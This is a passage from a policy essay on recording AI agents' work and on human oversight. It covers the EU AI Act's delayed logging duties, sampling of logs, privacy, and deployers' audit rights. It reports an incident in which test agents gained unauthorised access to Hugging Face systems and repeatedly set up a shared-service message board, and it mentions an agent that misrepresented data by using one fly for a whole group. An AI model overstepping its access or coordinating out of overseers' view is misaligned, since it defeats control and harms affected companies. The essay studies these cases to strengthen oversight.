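None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and gives delayed technical standards as one reason. It has been in force since 27 July 2026.

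| System | When Articles 12, 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product, such as a lift | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly from that date |
| High-risk and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if unchanged |

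The exemption for older systems could leave an unchanged system with a poor log in private use indefinitely.

The Act also covers few of the cockpits and plants where these problems first arose. EU lawmakers and regulators must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write new aviation rules. The Commission must write matching requirements into separate machinery rules that apply by 2 August 2028. An ordinary coding agent would usually not count as high-risk.

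Regulation 157 is narrower, but it is already in force and much more specific. An inspector can check whether a car logged a request to take over. It is harder to check whether a company's log covers all events "relevant for" identifying risks, because the company first has to decide which events those are.

### Logs that nobody reads

The most obvious objection to keeping full records is that people rarely read them in time. Even a simple request to a group of agents can produce thousands of words, and no user will read that much every time. Manheim and Homewood add that an audit works only if the auditors can identify what happened. A second reviewer may notice something the first overlooked, but won't catch an error that neither of them understands.

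A log can be useful even if no one reads all of it. Reviewers can check a random sample of withheld items, and the operator can look up a single item when something seems wrong. Passi and Singh propose that builders let users click on part of an agent's output to see the steps that produced it. A scientist who doubted one average could then see which flies went into it without reading the rest of the log. The link has to lead to the recorded steps, because an agent's later explanation of its work may be wrong.

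Even when somebody reads a warning, it may not reach the person who can act on it. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) examines an incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's security responders had noticed that agents were using a shared software service as a message board, and had advised that the tests could continue. The people who led a later security response didn't know about the message board. They fixed the weakness they had found, the tests resumed, and the agents set up a message board again. More records would not have solved this problem. Singh wants one safety team to assess the findings of both research and security staff and to have the authority to refuse a restart of the tests.

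### Cost and privacy

Storing text is cheap. A refinery that logs 10,000 events a day at one kilobyte each produces less than four gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Video takes far more space, and one proposal for the new driverless-vehicle rules would require vehicles to record images only for the seven seconds before and after a triggering event (GlobalAutoRegs). The larger expense is usually people's time, which a company can control by sampling the records.

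Privacy is a more serious objection, because a complete record of what a system showed its operator also records how she responded. A manager could use it to discipline her for every slow reply, and she might then avoid opening warnings she has no time to deal with. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but this notice doesn't limit what the employer does with the log. Aviation offers more protection by restricting who may hear cockpit recordings and often keeping pilots' names out of routine analysis. A plant could likewise let safety reviewers see the full log while giving managers only totals.

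### Authority to act on what the records show

A user who finds a problem may not be allowed to do anything about it. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for failures that others made likely. To avoid this, they divide the work of oversight between builders and deployers. Builders should make an agent's work inspectable and give users practical ways to limit it. Deployers should provide the time, training and staff for oversight, and specify who can halt the agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or contest a result.

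IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight, when they need a named reviewer with defined powers and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most mid-sized companies have a record-keeping policy, but often can't show that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

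Passi and Singh also want deployers to secure audit rights before they adopt an agent. The contract should guarantee access to the logs relevant to an incident, allow an independent assessment, and set out how long the supplier keeps data and what it must disclose. The deployer should define beforehand what counts as an incident, including cases where the result was acceptable but the method was not. The agent that used one fly to represent the whole group would then have to appear in an incident report, even though its numbers were right.

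The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows why such rights should exist before anything goes wrong. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, enough to reconstruct how the agents worked together. But the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's planned remedies and the quality of its own investigation. METR also acknowledged that concern about whether developers would invite future investigations influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its main conclusions.

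An investigator with a contractual or legal right of access would have less reason for that concern. A large hospital group might get a contractual right by refusing to buy without one. A small company that rents an agent from a large supplier probably can't do that, so it would need a legal right.
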